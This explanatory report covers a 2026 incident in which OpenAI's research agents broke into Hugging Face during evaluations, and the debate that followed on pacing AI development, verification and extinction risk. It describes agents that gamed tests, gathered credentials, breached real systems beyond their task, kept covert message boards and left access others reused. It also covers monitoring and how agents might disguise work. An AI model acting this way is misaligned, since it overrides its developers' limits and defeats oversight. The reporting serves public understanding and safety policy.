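The wider pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company suspended this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Smaller-scale training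 continued, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the incident. OpenAI had briefly slowed part of its own work, which is much less than the industrywide option Anthropic had described in June.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July it had monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in happened. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of its strongest models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible,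 but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, and they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

In the same month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### The dispute over the "critical" threshold

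OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model.

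Days after the disclosure, several outside experts argued that the research model had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, both thought so on a plain reading. Johnson allowed that the phrase about severity left room for doubt, since it might require more serious flaws than those the agents had used. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold.

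In August OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical. Astra took no part in the break-in, so OpenAI must not have given the research model that rating, and the announcement gives no reason for this.

The critics have the better case on the wording about new attacks. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had given these agents even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face. A defender of OpenAI could reply that the threshold describes a single model's ability, whereas hundreds of agents pooled their work here and started from credentials that people had left exposed. The rating made little practical difference for the research model, because OpenAI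 stopped using that model anyway. The dispute matters more for the policy, because OpenAI both promised to halt and decides whether the condition for halting has been met.

### Bearing on the risk of extinction

Some of those closest to the incident described it in mild terms. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. It ran destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud systems only as simulations. Most of its 17,600 actions failed. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that led one another astray. OpenAI also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when given the instructions and software setup of its public products.

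OpenAI takes a graver view as well. In its August account, it called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. That finding makes it harder to treat the OpenAI case as a freak accident.

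The break-in is good evidence that training can produce aims the developer did not intend, which is one part of the argument about extinction. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the tasks, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get a passing score by other means. When the company reviewed its records, it found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Erasing the message board did not help for long, because the model had learned to make another.

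The agents collected credentials and access in order to pass a test, and a leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the search there turned up nothing useful. The incident therefore does not show that the agents wanted power. Those who fear extinction would answer that their argument does not depend on AI wanting power, only on access being useful for almost any aim, and the agents' behavior was consistent with that.

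The break-in also does not show that agents could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Several accepted the end of their own runs for the sake of the group. The attack dwindled when many runs stopped, and Hugging Face ended it by cutting off access. Individual agents' work did outlast them, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different OpenAI model found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That made the clean-up harder, but people still completed it.

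Whether a more capable model would do the same depends partly on how well developers can correct the behaviour. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting routes into surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use these routes 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is progress on a known fault, but a test modelled on one incident provides little evidence of how Astra would behave in situations its developers have not foreseen.

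### Opinion inside the companies

On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI's Sam Altman described the break-in only as "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", DW reported. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it "something to take very seriously" in an interview with Fortune (2026). A week later, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI might need to pace the rate of AI development, according to Forkast. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon, and whom many treat as an unofficial voice of the company, seemed "spooked", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

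The podcast appearance was on 28 July, the same day employees of four competing companies published their statement on pacing. By mid-August, Pachocki was telling reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" about both OpenAI's own safeguards and preparing for other developers to reach the same capabilities.

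## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a statement of about 150 words, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the wording.

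### The text

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the full statement. The signers say that AI could bring a dramatically better future, but that this is "not guaranteed". They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict exactly how much faster AI would then progress, but they see "a real risk" that its abilities will grow beyond what people can understand or control. Anthropic had made much the same argument in June, when it raised the option of a pause.

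The signers write that society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They say this option does not exist yet because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and because the world lacks the technology and institutions to slow everyone together.

In a single sentence, the signers ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request covers only the most advanced work on using AI to develop AI, so it excludes driverless cars and drug discovery. "Support" could mean leading the effort, paying for it or only taking part.

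The signers describe their request as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. Nolan says the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting some releases with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz reads the signers' reference to existing work as a pitch to the White House. But checks on releases do little about automated research, which companies carry out internally, often with models they never release to the public, such as the research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

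Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in a comment on the statement's website that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders cannot examine. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved this comment, 69 others and the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of the launch.

The statement proposes no law, budget or deadline. It leaves open who would decide on a slowdown, what would trigger one and how it would end, and it commits no company to anything. The word "extinction" does not appear. Mowshowitz cites the policy researcher Tim Fist, who points out that the statement lacks the kind of evidence that would convince lawmakers. Even some signers wanted more detail. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI development means.

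### Who signed

The list had 1,134 signers on the day of the launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Mowshowitz gives a total of 1,224 for the next day, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 for 30 July, and the software developer Willison gives 1,324 by 2 August.

Almost half of the signers worked at Anthropic. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at three companies with the number of employees each had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprints the results:

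| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 4% of the three workforces had signed within a day. This figure relies on rough LinkedIn totals, which include people in sales, recruitment and other non-research jobs. Some of the signers listed under Google work outside DeepMind. Not signing on the first day is weak evidence of disagreement, since many employees may not have heard about the statement by then.

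Support was much stronger among prominent researchers. Anthropic's signers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. SmarterX also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was on the list from the first day. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

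OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, though neither endorsement included a promise to slow down. OpenAI wrote that progress might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, and said it hoped to help build the tools to do so. Anthropic linked its support to its June research. Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

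The signers disagreed about how soon a slowdown should come. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan made in advance to one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta, who worked on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. The 1,324 signatures therefore measure support for preparing for a slowdown, and not every signer wanted one now.

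Rep. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) backed the statement on 4 August. In *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026) also called for clear, mandatory AI rules, which the signers had not requested.

### Why no company slows down alone

A company that slows down while its rivals continue may lose customers, investors and staff. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", after a problem in game theory. In a simple version, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each company, considering both profit and safety. Company A's result comes first.

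| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Promises don't solve the problem, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

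Now suppose that a company caught racing loses 2 points, and that the probability of being caught is *p*. Racing then yields an average of 4 − 2*p* against a rival that slows and 1 − 2*p* against a rival that races. Slowing yields 3 and 0 in those cases, so if *p* is above one half, each company does better by slowing, whatever the other does. In general, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from racing, which is 1 point here. A penalty of 4 points would work if the chance of detection were above one quarter.

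An agreement could fail if the value of racing alone rose from 4 to 6, perhaps because AI was about to start improving itself. Racing while a rival slows would then gain 3 points, so a penalty of 2 would not deter it even if detection were certain.

The penalty also has to arrive before the cheating country has won. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem in a more detailed game between two countries. Cooperation can last in this model if neither country has to spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which everyone stopped, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's simulation, cooperation holds until month 25.5 if both countries do matched and verified safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month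 31.8. These months depend on Gan's assumptions, but any pause that lets chips accumulate would face the same difficulty.

The simple game also assumes that racing alone is a company's best result. A company that expected racing to end in catastrophe would rate it lower. If racing alone were worth only 2, each company would prefer to slow if it expected the other to do so, and would race only out of fear that the other was racing. Reassurance would then matter more than punishment, and a public statement by rivals' employees could help. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in China as well as the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

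### How to detect a company that races

The largest projects are fairly easy to detect, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips that few factories can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. They think governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

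Counting the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites in public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. An official international register has been proposed but does not yet exist.

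Satellites could help find undeclared data centres. One automated system recognised every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 such chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a hundred of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice.

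Basic inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. However, no international agreement gives AI inspectors access to data centres.

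Once inside, they would also have to find out what the chips are doing. A company could claim that a data centre was serving customers while using it to train a new model. Researchers have proposed measuring power use and network traffic, building reporting functions into chips, and rerunning parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thinks these methods need significant development first. Noahpinion's August list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, calls for faster work on such technology.

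Research by AI agents is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody knows how to find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to notice. But they can do much of the early work in secret.

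For now, a secret project needs human experts as well as chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find out what they are doing. Governments could use both immediately. If AI agents take over the research, however, a secret project may need only chips, and fewer people will know enough to report it.

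Companies that accept monitoring could let software scan their agents' written reasoning and code for forbidden research. Many AI companies already run programs that look for other banned uses, and Scher thinks extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the scan covers every chip, or to stop agents from disguising their work. OpenAI's staff were slow to notice what their own agents were doing in July, which is a discouraging sign for monitoring.

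In terms of the game, the chance of detection may be well above one half for a giant training run and far below it for a few agents on hidden chips. This is a problem for the signers because they most want to pace automated research, which may be hard to detect when agents do it on hidden chips. Limits on large training runs would still slow that research, because the agents' ideas have to be tested at scale.

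### Plan A and the state lawmakers' framework

Nineteen days before the statement, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", had published a much more detailed design. *AI 2040* presents its recommendation, "Plan A", as a story about the coming years in which a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, lists the steps. Each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, and inspectors check that chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which obliges frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should share "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a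 finished model.

Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Open research would let outsiders check whether a company was working safely and what values it was giving its AI. Other companies and countries could also catch up, so nobody would hold a monopoly. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, the danger that Gan's model describes.

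Life under this slowdown would still change very fast. AI development would pause in the mid-2030s with systems that outperform top human experts, and countries would limit economic growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, and a public dividend would support the rest.

Kokotajlo thinks governments could verify the deal because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But 1% of today's 20 million chips is about 200,000, far more than researchers need to develop new algorithms in secret. Kokotajlo replies that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, which is less convincing when the open projects are not advancing. hardlyworking1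 accepts that a pause can't stop every secret project and that the risk grows the longer it lasts.

The plan also has political gaps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it details how governments would see each other's computing but contains no procedure for making decisions. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that an American president could not simply impose the plan, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve treaties. The plan's authors put the chance that governments will adopt anything like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

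On 3 September, five state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued a proposal that would not depend on the US or Chinese government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves and let third parties verify it. They would coordinate until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. The lawmakers did not see this as a substitute for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

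Their one-page letter leaves the companies to decide what to limit, how to measure progress on safety and what to do about a company that cheats. The obvious penalty is that the others would go back to racing. In the game above, this can be enough to deter cheating if the companies play repeatedly. A company that cheats gains 1 point in the first round, by getting 4 instead of 3, and then loses 2 points in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. It gains nothing overall as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But if a single round's lead is enough to win the race for good, the penalty doesn't work, because there are no later rounds.

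The framework could start much sooner than Plan A and would need no treaty, but it would cover only the companies that joined. A Chinese developer or a new American one could ignore it. Plan A covers more of the world and gives governments the power to enforce limits, but it requires cooperation between two rival states. The framework might help prepare for an agreement between governments, because its verifiers would gain practice in monitoring frontier companies.

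### The antitrust problem

An agreement among competitors to delay new products is the kind of conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies that fix prices also all profit from restraint while each is tempted to cheat, so the payoffs in the game could describe a cartel as well as a safety agreement. US courts generally treat agreements among rivals to fix prices or restrict output as illegal regardless of any benefits, but they weigh the benefits and harms of other kinds of cooperation.

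Safety may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from dangerous work. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would still compete on price and would delay only models that nobody knew how to control. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

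Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation even where the law would allow it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often privately blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of joint work on security. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on how competitors could collaborate. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said in April 2026 that companies should not be "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

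In September a new lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

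Lawyers and economists still disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions from November, asks whether existing principles are enough to distinguish narrow safety cooperation from collusion. They probably are when companies share test results or warn one another about attacks, but an agreement to hold back models is much harder to justify under them. Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This gives the signers a practical reason to address the government as well as their employers.

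### Objections to the statement

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the statement existed but thought it badly understated the danger. In a clause-by-clause commentary that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares compares the opening sentence to engineers promoting a bridge's effect on commutes when experts disagree only about how likely it is to collapse. He says expert estimates of the chance that AI will destroy civilisation range from 2% to more than 90%. He argues that the phrase "emerging risks" is ambiguous because readers will think of agents hacking companies, while many signers mean the end of humanity. He also argues that security measures and oversight would do little against a self-improving superintelligence. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

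Mowshowitz agrees that the opening is too soft and prefers Soares' version of the later clause, but he thinks many people would not have signed if the statement had said "stop". On this view the ambiguity is deliberate, because people can support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on how bad the risk is. The signers' comments support this, since some fear extinction and others don't think the current pace is dangerous. The statement worked better as a way to gather allies than as a warning, because a member of Congress who read only the text would not learn that some signers fear for everyone's life.

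Other critics saw any global effort to control AI as the start of "international tyranny". The writer Daniel Faggella replied that tyranny and uncontrolled AI were both terrible extremes, and that the statement sought a middle ground. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines shared some of the critics' concern. Drago wrote that many plans for a pause concentrate power, and that people are more likely to produce a bad plan if they invent it in a crisis. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single world regulator.

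Fear of tyranny is more reasonable for a ban on AI research than for a limit on training, because policing research requires more intrusive surveillance. Counting chips in large data centres would barely affect ordinary people, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues in defence of Plan A. The plan would restrict home computers' chips only if production roughly doubled from its current level, and manufacturers could then redesign them to be useless for training AI. Scher's list of possible measures for policing research includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these for political repression.

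A slowdown could also protect the leading companies. Their rivals would have less chance to overtake them, and small developers might struggle to pay for inspections. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the statement but declared firm opposition to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Limits on only the largest training runs would mainly restrict the leading companies, and Plan A would also make them publish the methods that keep them ahead. But an exemption that let those companies set the pace of development in private would give them much more control over who could catch up.

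## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the estimates of extinction

The July statement discussed losing control of AI but did not mention extinction. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had signed it, resigned and said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Senior colleagues replied that he was right, and one of them estimated the probability.

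### Coxon's charge

Coxon had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and had been at Anthropic for four months. On 8 September he wrote in a series of seven posts on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

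Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they expected every rival to behave less responsibly and so felt they had to get there first, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In posts reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he predicted that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private.

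Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He quit because of the pressure to race and the growing difficulty of monitoring models that detect when someone is testing them.

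In his sixth post, Coxon wrote that fixing the problem might take costly measures "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*. This went further than the July statement he had signed, which called only for the means to slow down. Coxon also wrote that the last stage of the race should not begin "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He urged researchers at the companies to consider whether to stay quiet or demand different conditions.

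Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that. He still holds shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. Critics soon attacked his record, and some claimed he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks. Gary Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, defended him in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus pointed out that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years, and found no real evidence for a claim that he was a Democratic operative.

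By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Some of the reach was planned, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg also attributes it to existing public opposition to data centres and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

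### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

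Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within a few years. Marks explained that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. Present methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but can't reliably align it. As far as there is a plan, it is to make AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's models. That plan depends on models building their successors, and Anthropic warned in June that small faults could compound in this process.

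Marks also wrote that more senior employees worry more. If senior people see more evidence, this is a reason to take the fear seriously. But many of the people who founded these companies were motivated partly by worry about extinction, as Benthall (2026) notes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. The founders and their first hires are now senior, and many of them were worried before they had any inside evidence.

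Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said the companies should slow down. Paul Christiano, who shares the fear of losing control, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September. Paddo argues that these replies changed what the resignation meant, because people still in their jobs were willing to confirm a departing employee's claim.

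They confirmed Coxon's description of opinion inside the companies. Their agreement is good evidence of what safety researchers at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because these people read the same papers, work on the same systems and talk to one another every day.

### "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published "An Alien Mind" two days before Coxon resigned, so his warning was independent of the resignation. He gave no probability of extinction, but wrote that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence and that governments should make international coordination a top priority.

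He wants to turn the companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into standards that every developer must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns in the meantime, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

The essay also shows how hard that would be for OpenAI. Pachocki, its chief scientist, does not think that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for researchers collectively. But OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way for it to stay at the frontier. Coxon had said that OpenAI's staff failed to grasp the stakes, but Pachocki clearly understands them, and his reason for continuing is much the same as the one Coxon heard at Anthropic.

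Pachocki's second reason is that past advances in alignment and monitoring came out of general AI progress. He thinks researchers probably can't develop a good theory of how training generalises without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore wants an automated researcher partly to work on alignment. In September its agents were some way from doing this unsupervised. Fortune (2026) reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and that staff handed over very little high-level planning to them.

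### What an extinction estimate means

Hubinger's estimate of "greater than 10%" is a degree of belief. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. The number is still meaningful, because someone who sincerely holds it should find extinction more likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. It is a minimum, so it would fit a belief of 11% or of 50%.

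One can estimate such a number by breaking the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 that superintelligence arrives within the decade, 0.4 that it escapes human control if it arrives, and 0.4 that it kills everyone if it escapes. The result is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.112, or about 11%. These inputs are invented for illustration and are not Hubinger's. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

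| | Arrives | Escapes control | Kills everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Later arrival | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Harder to control | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Every step 0.1 lower | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Every step 0.1 higher | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| A sceptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| A pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Changing the estimate for each step by 0.1 halves or nearly doubles the result, and few people could defend 0.4 against 0.5. The sceptic's and the pessimist's results differ by a factor of about 180, although neither has made an arithmetical mistake. Asking such people which step they disagree about is more useful than comparing their results.

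The method leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus, and these would have to be added. It can also make the estimate too low, because a person who splits the story into ten steps and cautiously gives each one 0.8 ends up with 11%, despite rating every step as likely.

A middling estimate may also combine two very different possibilities. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to prove easy, with a 5% chance of losing control, or hard, with a 75% chance. The average is the 0.4 used above, though the researcher doesn't think the risk is 0.4 in either case. Evidence about which case is real would change the estimate substantially. Axios makes a similar point when it says that 10% can be shorthand inside a company for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm and would never board a plane with those odds.

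A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so his view implies a risk that rises over time. If the risk were zero for the first five years and constant for the next five, it would be about 2% a year in those later years.

People can disagree greatly about the probability of extinction but less about policy. With about 8 billion people alive, even the sceptic's 0.4% means 32 million expected deaths, and governments spend heavily to prevent smaller risks. But slowing AI would have drawbacks too, including delayed medical advances, and a sceptic can reasonably object to accepting them on the basis of three guesses multiplied together.

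### Comparing the published figures

Famous people's estimates may refer to different outcomes, though press reports often present them as answers to the same question. According to the writer Andrew Doyle, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% refers to extinction within thirty years, but other accounts describe it as the chance of a catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Axios also reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%.

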